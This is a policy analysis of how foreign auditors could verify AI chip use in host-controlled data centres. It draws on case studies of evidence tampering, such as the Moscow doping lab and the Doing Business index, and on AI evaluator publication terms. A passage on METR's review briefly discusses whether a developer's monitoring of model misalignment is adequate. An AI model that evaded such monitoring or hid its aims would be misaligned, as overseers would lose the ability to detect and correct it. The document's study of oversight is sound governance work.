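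A data centre could adopt the same rule for its hardware, since nobody could move thousands of chips in two hours. But short-notice visits would do little to detect a customer who is barred from using the facility.

In 2021, after Britain left the EU, its Office for Nuclear Regulation took over Euratom's role in inspecting Urenco's English plant at Capenhurst. The British state, which owns a third of Urenco, now supplies the plant's regular inspectors. The IAEA can also inspect the plant, but under an agreement that Britain, as a nuclear-weapon state, entered voluntarily. Euratom and the IAEA both still inspect Urenco's Dutch plant at Almelo, so a relying party has more independent evidence about Almelo than about Capenhurst.

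### The World Bank's "Doing Business" index

The World Bank, a development lender, belongs to its member governments. For almost two decades it ranked them in a yearly report, *Doing Business*, by how easy their rules made it to run a company. In June 2020 Bank staff reported irregularities in the data for two editions, and the Bank later hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm's report, *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021), draws on 80,000 documents and more than three dozen interviews with current and former employees.

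China ranked 78th in the 2017 edition of the World Bank's Doing Business index, and its officials repeatedly complained that this did not reflect their reforms. The Bank was then seeking more capital from its members, and China's support mattered. The draft of the next edition put China at 85th, because countries with similar scores had improved faster. Aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, and then its chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, discussed with the index's staff how to improve China's ranking.

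| Option | China's rank | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the original data | 85 | Staff approved it for printing, then withdrew it |
| Add Hong Kong's data | 70 | Georgieva rejected it for political reasons |
| Count only the better of Beijing and Shanghai | Above 85th place | Staff dropped it because other countries would also rise |
| Change three data points | 78 | The Bank published it |

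For the final option, a small group looked for data that were open to "reasonable question" and that they could change with the "least damage" to the rest of the report. One change gave China more credit for a law on secured lending, about which experts disagreed. An outside reader would have seen only that China's rank had stayed the same. Each judgement might have been defensible on its own, but the staff had chosen them to produce a particular rank.

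The draft of the World Bank's Doing Business 2020 ranked Jordan as the most improved country, ahead of Saudi Arabia. Simeon Djankov, a founder of the index who by then supervised it, told staff to find a way to move Jordan down. An employee went to Jordan and found its data were correct, so the team raised Saudi Arabia's score instead. Saudi Arabia was paying the Bank for advice, some of it on reforms that the index measured. Machen and colleagues concluded that a senior official probably wanted to reward Saudi Arabia for its role at the Bank, including these contracts.

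The investigators did not accuse Chinese officials of misconduct and found no proof that Kim had directly ordered improper changes. Staff said they feared losing their jobs if they refused, and some on short-term contracts also feared losing their right to stay in the United States. The index had few written rules they could have cited to justify refusing.

#### The responses

Georgieva, by then head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), rejected the findings about her in *Statement by IMF Managing Director Kristalina Georgieva on the Report on Investigation* (Georgieva, 2021). According to Rappler, her lawyer complained that the investigators had never told her she was a subject of the inquiry or let her respond to its findings. Kim said that he had wanted information about China's rank and that aides might have mistaken this for an instruction to improve it. Djankov denied revising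 the 2018 edition. He attributed the Saudi change to two officials in the Bank's Middle East division, who denied asking for Jordan's removal from first place.

Shanta Devarajan, who helped oversee the 2018 edition, said he had never felt pressure to change China's scores. He recalled that Georgieva had asked staff to verify the numbers "without compromising the integrity of Doing Business", and said the lawyers had left those words out. He described some of the changes as corrections of coding errors or necessary judgements. Joseph Stiglitz, a former chief economist of the Bank, called the investigation "a hatchet job", according to Rappler.

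The IMF's board, which represents member governments including China's, held its own review and kept Georgieva in her post. Kurtenbach (2021), in *IMF backs Kristalina Georgieva after report she had ranking data manipulated*, quotes the board's statement that the review "did not conclusively demonstrate" an improper role, which falls short of clearing her. Her part remains in dispute, but there is stronger evidence that staff adjusted the data with China's rank in mind, since emails from the time record their search for a better result.

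The World Bank ended its Doing Business index on 16 September 2021 and promised a new approach to assessing business conditions (World Bank, 2021). It published the first edition of a successor in 2024. WilmerHale was due to send a second report, on possible staff misconduct, to the Bank's human resources department rather than its board, according to Bretton Woods Project's *Death of Doing Business report greatly exaggerated as World Bank announces rebranding* (2021).

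For an inspectorate, the China case is more worrying than a simple bribe because the Bank's leaders needed a large member's goodwill for reasons unrelated to the index, and they could see the draft ranking before publication. An IAEA Director General waiting for a large overdue payment could face a similar temptation, although inspectors' measurements leave less room for judgement than a score for lending law does.

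### Inspectors who serve the host's rivals

According to WilmerHale, the 2020 edition of the index also treated Azerbaijan too harshly. Djankov distrusted the government and suspected it of influencing the people who supplied the country's data. The team's check confirmed most of the country's reforms, but Djankov had three of them left out, which removed Azerbaijan from the list of top improvers. He maintained that this was the right decision.

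UN inspectors in Iraq faced a more serious charge. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council created a special commission, UNSCOM, to eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Iraq deceived the inspectors and denied until 1995 that it had produced biological weapons. UNSCOM turned to governments for intelligence, equipment and experts, many of whom stayed on their governments' payrolls.

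In January 1999 the Washington Post and the Boston Globe reported that the United States had used UNSCOM to gather intelligence on Iraq for its own purposes. That March the Post reported that American spies had hidden listening devices in UNSCOM's monitoring equipment without its leaders' knowledge, and had intercepted military messages unrelated to banned weapons. Richard Butler, who led UNSCOM, denied letting any government use it for spying.

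By then the inspectors had already left Iraq, in December 1998, on the day American and British bombing began. Iraq had long accused them of espionage, and the reports made that accusation much harder to dismiss. In December 1999 the UN replaced UNSCOM with a new commission, UNMOVIC, whose inspectors worked for the UN instead of their own governments. Iraq did not admit them until November 2002, so nearly four years passed without UN weapons inspections of this kind.

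The newspaper reports did not show that UNSCOM's findings about Iraqi weapons were wrong. An inspector can report accurately to the UN and still pass secrets to a government that wants to bomb the site. At a data centre, those secrets could include the building's weak points or the identities of military customers. Even a host with no violations would then have a good reason to keep the auditor out.

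An auditor who favours a rival may also report violations that do not exist. Let *f* be the probability that the auditor wrongly accuses a compliant facility. Using *p* for the share of facilities in violation and *d* for the detection rate, as before, and assuming no suppression, the chance that an accused facility is really in violation is:

P(violation | adverse report) = pd / [pd + (1 − p)f]

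When 20 per cent of facilities are in violation (p = 0.2) and the auditor accuses 90 per cent of them (d = 0.9), every accusation is correct if the auditor never accuses a compliant facility. If the auditor falsely accuses 10 per cent of compliant facilities, the chance that an accused facility is in violation falls to 69 per cent. At 30 per cent, it falls to 43 per cent, so most accused facilities are innocent. The auditor must therefore be independent of the host's rivals as well as the host, because a relying party cannot safely act on accusations from an auditor who works for a rival.

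### Which features seem to matter

Rival inspectors, as in ABACC, have a strong reason to report what they find, but they may also exaggerate or spy. A second, neutral inspectorate can limit the exaggeration. Suppose 20 per cent of facilities are in violation and each inspector detects 90 per cent of violations. The rival raises false alarms at 30 per cent of compliant facilities, and the neutral inspector at 5 per cent. If relying parties act only when the neutral inspector independently confirms the rival's finding, the chance that an accusation is correct rises from 43 to 93 per cent, but the share of violations caught falls from 90 to 81 per cent. Double inspection does not prevent spying, so inspectors also need limits on what they can take away, such as those at Urenco's plants.

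The evidence for these features comes from a few cases, and nobody has tested them the way Duflo and colleagues tested audit rules in Gujarat. In addition, the countries that Euratom and ABACC inspect have mostly wanted to pass.

Stable funding is easier to design. UNMOVIC received 0.8 per cent of the revenue from Iraq's UN-supervised oil sales, so it did not have to wait for any one government's yearly payment. Iraq could have cut that income only by selling less oil, which would have cost it far more. A levy on AI chips would work similarly, but if one country's companies supplied nearly all the chips, its government could cut off the money by stopping sales. An inspectorate would be safer if it collected from several exporting countries and kept enough in reserve to operate for two years without its largest source.

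## How evidence is collected inside a building the host controls

An inspectorate with secure funding would still have to collect its evidence in the host's building. Inspectors bring their own instruments so that they don't have to take the operator's word, but the instruments need power, network connections and someone to look after them between visits. At a co-owned data centre, the people who meet these needs may answer to the state.

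### What the host still controls

Once inspectors are inside, the host usually still controls:

- the building, including its locks, its alarms and whatever lies behind its walls
- the power supply, and often the meters that measure it
- the internal network and the lines that leave the site
- the staff, who may have a legal duty to keep secrets from foreigners or to help the security services
- customs and visas, and so the arrival of the inspectors and their equipment
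- the instruments themselves, if a local company supplies or repairs them

At a private data centre, the company holds some of these powers and the government holds the rest. Co-ownership makes it easier for them to combine their powers. A ministry that sees an auditor's visa application can warn the operator's managers of the visit the same day, and both the ministry and the operator would lose money if the visit went badly.

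### One reading, from the meter to the report

Suppose an auditor wants to know how hard the 20,000 chips in the earlier example are working, and installs an electricity meter. If each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, the site draws 28 megawatts at full load. The reading can go wrong at five points:

1. Current flows through the cable that the meter is attached to. A cable that the auditor doesn't know about would bypass the meter.
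2. The meter turns the current into a number. Someone could adjust it to read low.
3. The number travels over the building's network, where someone could change it or substitute an old one.
4. A computer stores the number with the date and time. Whoever administers the computer could edit the record or reset the clock.
5. The auditor compares the number with the operator's list of jobs. The list may be false even if the number is correct.

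Encryption can protect a meter reading on the network and in storage, but only a physical inspection can rule out a hidden cable or an altered meter. An error of 1 per cent in the reading is 280 kilowatts, or the power used by 200 chips. The roughly 570 chips that could trigger the November export rule would use about 800 kilowatts, so the meter could detect them if they were additional to the declared chips and the auditor knew how heavily the declared chips were being used. If the barred customer was renting some of the declared chips, total power use would look normal.

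### The Moscow anti-doping laboratory

The clearest example of a state altering evidence in a facility it controlled comes from sport. Until 2015, a Moscow laboratory was the only one in Russia accredited by the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), which sets the rules for drug testing. An athlete's urine sample went through much the same stages as the meter reading, and Russian officials interfered at several of them.

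The Court of Arbitration for Sport's *CAS 2020/O/6689 World Anti-Doping Agency v. Russian Anti-Doping Agency* summarises how the scheme worked. When a first test suggested doping, an intermediary obtained the athlete's name from Russia's anti-doping agency, RUSADA. A deputy sports minister then decided whether to "save" the athlete. If he chose to, the laboratory stopped testing, reported a negative result to WADA and falsified its own database to match.

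The two sets of records did not always agree. *The Independent Person 2nd Report* (McLaren, 2016), which WADA commissioned, describes a prominent athlete's testosterone test. The laboratory had told WADA that the ratio of testosterone to a related hormone was a normal 1.3, but the figure in its own database was 6.7, which is strong evidence of doping.

#### The swapped samples

A second test of the same urine would expose a false database entry, so the laboratory also replaced the urine. At the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, staff passed bottles at night through a hole in the wall between a secure room and the room next door. Officers of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, had found a way to open the supposedly tamper-proof caps. After the Games, an FSB team visited the Moscow laboratory about once a month, and staff replaced 5 to 20 samples a month. They kept a store of athletes'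 clean urine and added salt or water to match the density of the original.

In December 2014 WADA planned an unannounced visit to collect samples. Its inspectors needed official letters of invitation to get visas, so the sports ministry knew they were coming and told the laboratory on 11 December. The FSB team opened sample bottles the next day. The laboratory also destroyed 1,417 samples that were older than the 90 days for which the rules required storage. The inspectors arrived on 17 December, six days after the warning, whereas Urenco's enrichment plants get two hours' notice of an inspection.

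WADA removed 3,571 samples during this visit and two later ones. Grigory Rodchenkov, then the laboratory's director, later gave investigators a list of 37 samples that he knew had contained banned drugs. Forensic examiners could study 26 bottles from the list, and 25 had marks of tampering on their caps. Some urine samples from Sochi had salt levels impossible in a healthy person, and samples from two female ice hockey players contained male DNA. This physical evidence mattered more than Rodchenkov's testimony, because he had taken part in the fraud and had reasons to shift the blame.

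#### The altered database

In October 2017 a whistleblower gave WADA a copy of the laboratory's records for January 2012 to August 2015. WADA then asked Russia for the original data and the stored samples. By then the Investigative Committee, Russia's main federal investigating body, controlled the laboratory. The sports minister and the head of the national Olympic committee replied that the samples were potential evidence in a criminal case, and that handing them over would break Russian law.

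WADA's team finally copied more than 23 terabytes of data in January 2019, 15 months after the request. The Court of Arbitration for Sport found that someone had altered the data shortly beforehand:

- On 17 December 2018, the day WADA's technical team travelled to Moscow for a first attempt, someone set the database system's clock back to 2015. They deleted at least 450 backups, overwrote the empty disk space so that nobody could recover old files from it, and erased the record of these commands.
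- Between 1 and 9 January 2019, someone deleted 19,982 files. They also replaced the database with an earlier version, again after setting the clock back to 2015.
- On 16 January, while WADA's team was still making its copies, someone wiped a disk on another server.

Someone also changed the staff's internal messages, rewriting 3, inserting 10 and deleting 25. The new messages made it look as though Rodchenkov and a colleague had faked positive tests to extort money from athletes.

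Forensic experts from WADA and the University of Lausanne recovered some of the deleted files, and the original messages in them matched the whistleblower's copy. The rewritten messages also had identification numbers that were out of order. Some were too long for the space the originals had occupied, so the computer had stored them in two pieces. Whoever reset the clock in January had apparently confused the day and the month and entered 1 August instead of 8 January.

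#### Russia's explanation and the ruling

The Investigative Committee of Russia blamed Rodchenkov and unidentified others for the changes to the database. But Rodchenkov had left Russia by early 2016, and the last recorded remote connection to the laboratory's systems was in June of that year. The system administrator admitted resetting the clock and deleting files, but called this routine maintenance on an unstable system. A technical report that RUSADA itself submitted found no sign of instability. Russian experts said the administrator had deleted the 450 backups to free up space, though about 93 per cent of the disk was empty.

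RUSADA (2021) called the findings "flawed and one-sided". Its one reasonable complaint was that it never received all the files behind the whistleblower's copy. The arbitrators had refused to order their release after WADA warned that this could expose a confidential witness. But they found enough evidence of tampering without that copy, and RUSADA had told its own forensic expert not to analyse the Moscow data. The arbitrators considered another of RUSADA's forensic witnesses evasive, and The Insider's *Olympic deception* later reported that this witness was an FSB colonel.

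The arbitrators held RUSADA responsible because it had accepted a duty to obtain authentic data, even though WADA did not accuse it of altering anything. They reasoned that the rules would be "toothless" if an agency could escape them by blaming its government. An operator that promised an auditor authentic records could likewise be liable, even if a ministry had altered them.

In December 2020 the Court of Arbitration for Sport restricted Russian sport for two years, half the period WADA had requested. It warned that the shorter period was not an endorsement of the conduct of RUSADA or the Russian authorities.

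Enough evidence survived that, by April 2026, the data and samples from Moscow had led to 302 sanctions against 291 athletes (Nair, 2026, *Doping-Russian doping investigation hits milestone with over 300 sanctions, says WADA*). But WADA's investigators had warned that the tampering could hamper cases against up to 145 of the 298 athletes with the most suspicious samples, Inside the Games reported. The experts could more easily prove that someone had altered the database than restore every missing result.

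### Protecting the evidence

#### Seals, cameras and early inspection

A seal is useful only if inspectors can tell whether someone has opened it. The IAEA photographs the unique marks inside a metal seal before using it and checks them again afterwards. Forensic examiners also checked the caps of sample bottles from the Sochi Olympics for tampering, but only after the medals had been awarded. A data centre's seals would need regular checks, preferably in a laboratory outside the host country.

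Seals also protect only the openings that inspectors know about. In Sochi, the secure room had a hole in the wall. It is easiest for inspectors to look for such weaknesses during construction, before builders cover the pipes and cables. The IAEA did this at Japan's Rokkasho plant, which was designed to separate plutonium from used nuclear fuel. A chip supplier could ask for the same access while a data centre is being built and the host still wants the chips.

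Cameras can record what happens between visits. The IAEA puts its cameras in sealed housings so that tampering leaves traces. If a camera stops recording, the auditor loses its continuity of knowledge, as the IAEA did with Iran's centrifuges. Two cameras on separate power supplies are less likely to fail together by accident, so a gap in both recordings is harder to excuse.

#### Authenticated data

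Authentication proves that a measurement came from the intended device and wasn't altered. A meter can provide this proof by using a secret key to calculate a short code, called a digital signature, from each reading. If someone changes even one digit of the reading, the signature will no longer match when the auditor checks it. Numbering the readings in sequence also exposes deletions and repeats. But the auditor can't use a signature to detect a reading that was already wrong when the meter signed it.

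Computers can also reduce a file of any size to a "fingerprint" of about 32 bytes, which changes if anyone edits the file. If the Moscow laboratory had sent WADA a fingerprint of each day's records from 2012 onwards, the changes made in 2018 and 2019 would have been obvious. WADA would not have needed to see the records until it had a reason to ask for them. Fingerprints would not have exposed results that staff falsified before the day's records were complete.

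An auditor could ask a data centre to send daily cryptographic fingerprints of its customer and job records to an office abroad. This would cost almost nothing and reveal nothing about the customers. It would stop the operator from altering past records undetected after learning of an inspection, though the operator could still enter false information before each day's fingerprint is sent.

#### Devices in duplicate

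The auditor and the host each have reason to distrust a device the other built. The auditor may fear that a meter reads low, and the host may fear that it hides a microphone. One solution, developed by arms-control researchers for measuring nuclear warheads, is to build several identical copies to an agreed design and choose at random which one to use.

Suppose there are ten copies. The two sides draw one at random for the data centre and divide the other nine between them to dismantle. If the host has altered one copy, there is a 10 per cent chance that it is installed and a 90 per cent chance that it is among the nine. If the host has altered two or more, at least one is always among the nine. This assumes that the auditor can examine all nine, directly or alongside the host, and can recognise an alteration.

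The method doesn't help if all ten copies contain the same flawed component and neither side recognises the flaw. It also protects the device only until installation. After that, the device is in the host's building, so it needs a sealed case and further checks.

### Methods for monitoring chips

The table combines assessments from the two main surveys of proposed ways to check computing hardware and its use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) is the full paper behind the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposal to count chips. The other survey is the 2025 report by Baker and colleagues.

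| Method | What it can show | Readiness | What the auditor still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip count | The declared chips are in the building | Usable now | There are no undeclared chips elsewhere |
| Remote location check | A chip is roughly where the operator claims | Needs more secure chips or an added processor | Nobody has copied the chip's secret key |
| On-chip attestation | Which software a chip is running | Basic features exist, but major security problems remain | The host has not broken into the chip |
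| Network monitoring | Whether traffic between chips fits the declared job | Needs further research and suitable devices | The monitors cover every connection |
| Re-running sampled work | Whether a declared job produces the declared result | Needs a trusted data centre and better tests for faked work | The list of jobs is complete |

None of these methods identifies the customer who is paying for a job, so someone would still have to trace the reseller's clients.

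#### Attestation on the chip

A chip with on-chip attestation checks its software when it starts and signs a statement identifying what it is running. The auditor can compare this statement with the operator's records. Baker and colleagues write that this method could leave the smallest margin of error of all. Some of the security features it needs are already common because they also protect customers from hackers.

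These security features are mostly designed to stop attackers on the network. A host state could have the chip in its own laboratory for years. Older chips may therefore need replacing, which would be expensive at a site that has just bought 20,000 of them. The host may also distrust the chip's foreign manufacturer, and the auditor may distrust any component that the host's companies supplied.

#### Monitoring the network

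Large AI jobs require chips to exchange data constantly. A device called a network tap can copy this traffic and check whether it fits the job the operator declared. Baker and colleagues think some taps could be added to existing hardware, while the strongest versions would need redesigned equipment around the chips. Researchers still have to work out how to prove from the traffic that a cluster ran only the declared job.

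Scher and Thiergart favour a simpler way to prevent large training runs, which is to limit how much data can enter or leave each group of chips. In their example, 128 chips have fast connections to one another and a very slow connection to everything else. The group could still answer users' questions but could not easily join a training run spread across thousands of chips.

Suppose the 128 chips together produce 100,000 tokens, or short pieces of text, each second. At 4 bytes per token, a connection of 400 kilobytes a second can carry the output. In a simple form of distributed training, the group would also have to send an update for every number in the model. If the model has 100 billion numbers, at 2 bytes each, one full update is 200 gigabytes and would take almost six days to send over the same connection. A training run may need many thousands of these updates. Better methods of distributed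 training could shrink the updates, so the limit might have to become stricter over time.

Inspectors could check such a limit by examining the cables, without reading any customer's code. But the limit would not stop a barred customer from using a finished model.

#### Re-running sampled work

To check a declared job, the auditor can take a copy of the model saved partway through the job, repeat the next steps on other chips and compare the results. The results will rarely match exactly, because computers round numbers and may add them in a different order, so the auditor must allow for small differences. A dishonest operator could try to exploit that allowance. According to Baker and colleagues, detecting code and data designed to fool such tests is an open problem.

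The second data centre must be secure enough for the host to send it valuable models and trustworthy enough for the auditor to believe its results. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order". The host could fake both sets of results if it ran the second data centre, but it would probably refuse to send anything to one run by a rival. Both sides might accept a small facility in a third country, with guards and equipment from each.

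The auditor would also have to account for nearly all of the site's capacity, because an unverified 5 per cent could contain the 570 chips in the example.

#### People as a source of evidence

The Moscow case depended on insiders as well as forensic experts. Baker and colleagues note that how well whistleblower programmes work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. If each person who knows had a 2 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report that year would be 64 per cent with 50 such people and 10 per cent with five. A large covert training run would probably involve more people than putting a false name on a customer account.

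Staff at a state-owned site might also fear prosecution. According to The Insider, Rodchenkov now lives under protection in the United States, which is a lot to ask of a data-centre technician.

### Who draws the sample

An auditor can't open every server, so many of these checks rely on samples. If a share *q* of the chips has been altered and the auditor examines *n* chips at random, the chance of finding at least one altered chip is about:

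P(at least one found) = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Suppose 1 per cent of a site's 100,000 chips have been altered. An auditor who examines 300 chips at random has a probability of about 95 per cent (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one altered chip. A sample of 300 would work almost as well at a site with a million chips if 1 per cent were altered. But if only 0.1 per cent were altered, the auditor would need to examine about 3,000 chips for the same probability.

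The guarantee no longer holds if the host chooses the racks, the cabinets that hold the chips. A host that knows where the altered chips are can show the auditor 300 others, or 3,000, and the chance of finding a violation is zero. The host may not need to choose openly, because closing one room for repairs would have the same effect if all the altered chips were in it.

Auditors can also weaken a sample by accident, for example by opening six racks of 50 chips because that is quicker than finding 300 chips scattered across the site. If the 1,000 altered chips fill 20 of the 2,000 racks, the chance of picking at least one of those racks is only about 6 per cent. Even with a properly random sample of 300, a test that detects an altered chip only half the time lowers the chance of finding one to 78 per cent, and the auditor needs about 600 chips to get back to 95 per cent.

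To draw the sample fairly, each side can secretly write down a number, and both then reveal their numbers at the same time. The sum determines which chips to inspect. As long as one side picks its number at random, the other cannot steer the result. The inspectors should seal the racks before the draw so that nobody can move chips afterwards.

The list of chips must also come from somewhere other than the operator, because a chip missing from the list can never be drawn. In the earlier example, the manufacturer has the serial numbers of all 20,000 chips it sold, but its list would still omit any chips the operator bought from someone else.

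By the same arithmetic, the auditor needs to re-run only a small share of the work. Suppose the operator divides a year's work into 100,000 equal segments, and 1 per cent of the records are false. Re-running 300 random segments would give the auditor a 95 per cent chance of selecting at least one with a false record, and would take 0.3 per cent of the original computation. About 60 chips could do this for a site of 20,000 chips as the work proceeds, although a very large model might not fit on so few.

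### The host's fear of spying

A network tap that can detect a forbidden job can also expose a customer's model and data. A host has good reason to worry about instruments that foreigners install, given the reports that American spies hid listening devices in UN equipment in Iraq. Baker and colleagues accept that verification could expose sensitive information and concentrate power. They also warn about devices that can both monitor chips and shut them down, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

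Limited-output devices address part of this fear. In the late 1990s the United States, Russia and the IAEA began developing equipment to check plutonium from dismantled weapons without revealing the weapons' design. The equipment took detailed measurements inside a closed system but showed inspectors only a green or red light. A device in a data centre could similarly compare network traffic with the declared job and report only whether they matched.

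A device that gives one yes-or-no answer an hour would leak at most 8,760 bits of information a year. At that rate, stealing a model that fills a terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, would take more than 900 million years. But a single bit can matter if it reveals, for example, whether the armed forces have started using a closed section. The two sides therefore have to agree on the questions as well as the number of answers.

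The host needs to be sure that the device has no hidden transmitter, and the auditor needs to be sure that the light isn't always green. Dismantling randomly chosen copies can help with both. The auditor can also test the installed device by running a job that should turn the light red.

Protecting the host's privacy deprives the auditor of details needed to investigate a problem. A red light on the device could mean a barred job, a loose cable or an undeclared software update. If the host can dismiss every red light as a fault, the device is of little use. The agreement could instead allow a more intrusive check after a red light. For example, an engineer with a security clearance could examine that rack's records on site, with both sides present.

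## Who may publish the findings and who must act on them

When a red light leads an engineer to a barred customer's rack, the draft finding may go to the operator, a ministry and perhaps a board of governments before the chip supplier sees it. A host that cannot refute the finding may still be able to delay it for three months or redact the customer's name.

### Four powers over a finished finding

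Whoever handles a finding may be able to delay, partly redact, classify or ignore it, and all four powers have legitimate uses.

| Power | Legitimate reason | How it can hide a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Someone needs time to correct an error or fix a security flaw | The barred customer finishes its work before anyone reads the report |
| Redaction | The text contains trade secrets, personal data or details useful to a burglar | The missing passage contains the evidence |
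| Classification | The text would reveal military secrets | Outsiders lose the whole report, and anyone who describes it risks prosecution |
| Inaction | The evidence is weak, or a penalty would do more harm than the violation | Outsiders assume that a finding without consequences was unimportant |

Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for outside safety assessors include time to fix problems before publication. This makes sense for a security flaw, which attackers could exploit if they read about it before it was fixed. But an operator can remove a barred customer in an afternoon, so the need for time to fix the problem justifies a delay of a few days at most. If the customer rents 570 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second at 40 per cent efficiency, a 90-day delay allows it about 1.8 × 10²⁴ more operations.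 A 14-day limit would cut that to under 3 × 10²³.

Redaction is awkward in a compute audit because the confidential fact may be the finding itself. If a site served a barred customer, for example, the customer's name is a trade secret, but the manufacturer wants to know it. The auditor could name the customer in a report to the manufacturer and the export-control office, and disclose in a public version only that the site had a barred customer.

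### What AI developers let their assessors publish

The most detailed publication terms in AI come from companies that have recently let outsiders assess their models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI. A month later, OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors.

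The table draws on those announcements and three other accounts. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) covers the Anthropic terms. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives Transluce's own terms, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes Apollo's terms.

| Clause | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its assessors |
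|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | An agreed scope; OpenAI decides whether Transluce gets more |
| Control of the report | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can request a delay |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require it within set categories, and decides what falls within them | OpenAI can request it for confidential information; for Apollo, not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
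| Unreleased models | METR has published conclusions that draw on data about them | Transluce may not publish results about them |
| Disclosure of gaps | METR can disclose whether redactions mattered | Transluce and Apollo can explain how restrictions affected their conclusions |

Anthropic cannot block a METR report, but it decides whether its own redactions are justified. OpenAI's terms with Apollo limit the reasons for a redaction, which is valuable if someone other than OpenAI can enforce the limit. Transluce can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also receives Transluce's unredacted findings. If Transluce found a serious problem in an unreleased model, it could tell the committee but not the public. At a co-owned data centre, the equivalent would be a full report to the sovereign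 fund's directors, who might well fix the problem without disclosing it.

Apollo can publish information from a conversation with an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal. At a data centre, a similar rule would let the operator keep a technician's remark about a suspicious reseller out of the report until the auditor found independent evidence, such as invoices.

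OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo must also involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

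Anthropic compares METR's team with resident bank examiners, but a bank can't dismiss its examiners. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. It also quotes METR's disclosure that some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. These are fair objections to METR's formal independence, but METR has still published criticism of Anthropic. In October, it said the company's risk report was "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", where misalignment means that a model has harmful aims of its own.

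### When the missing evidence changes the conclusion

That criticism comes from Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked under older terms that let Anthropic veto the review, but Anthropic neither vetoed nor redacted it. They read Anthropic's internal report and, because of examples missing from the public version, thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They still agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. Someone who read only the public version could have reached the same conclusion about the risk while trusting the monitoring too much.

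The same Anthropic report estimated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions. The public version put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that the actual figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public version may have been accurate, but it left out how close the estimate was to two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR explains that, after reading the private report, it thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's own early-warning threshold in July.

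METR then made its own estimate, using Anthropic's internal data and interviews with its researchers from August to October. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) contains these conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company had the right to remove any non-public information, not only information in the set categories it announced in October.

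Anthropic said the redacted details could help other developers move faster, which is believable because a competitor would want to copy a method that doubled the pace of research. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. According to Brinsa, METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". A foreign export-control office would also have to rely on the auditor's judgement if a host let the auditor declare a data centre clean but kept the customer records secret.

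Redactions don't always have this effect. METR also assessed the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where the text notes otherwise, none of the four companies withheld anything else important to the report's conclusions. Readers of a redacted report therefore need to know how much each redaction matters as well as how many there are.

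### What secrecy law adds

A company that dislikes an assessor's work can end the assessor's access or sue for breach of confidentiality. A state can do both through an operator it owns, and it can also prosecute the auditor. Its secrecy law may forbid the auditor to disclose that something was left out of the report. METR's right to tell readers that a redaction mattered would be useless in a country that made such disclosure a crime.

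The United States is also secretive about its own AI tests. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to top AI models up to 30 days before release. In early November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that officials would not release details of the framework. They may have good reasons, since a published test is easier to cheat on. But a host state could cite the refusal if American officials asked it to publish an audit of its data centre.

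Governments could also give evaluators a legal right of entry, which would be harder to revoke than a company's permission. However, a state that also owned the facility could change the law that protected them. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic aims to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

### How a finding leads to action

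A published finding changes little unless someone has a reason to act on it. Chip suppliers have a reason because US regulators can hold it against them if they ignore a warning sign. A supplier that wants the sale may therefore prefer not to receive an adverse report. The auditor can address this by sending the report to the supplier and the export-control office at the same time.

International agreements often let a board vote on how to respond to a finding. Board members can then consider the context, but they can also delay acting. The IAEA's Board found Iran non-compliant in June 2025 but did not refer that finding to the Security Council until September 2026. A host government with allies on the board is therefore less likely to face consequences when an auditor honestly reports a violation.

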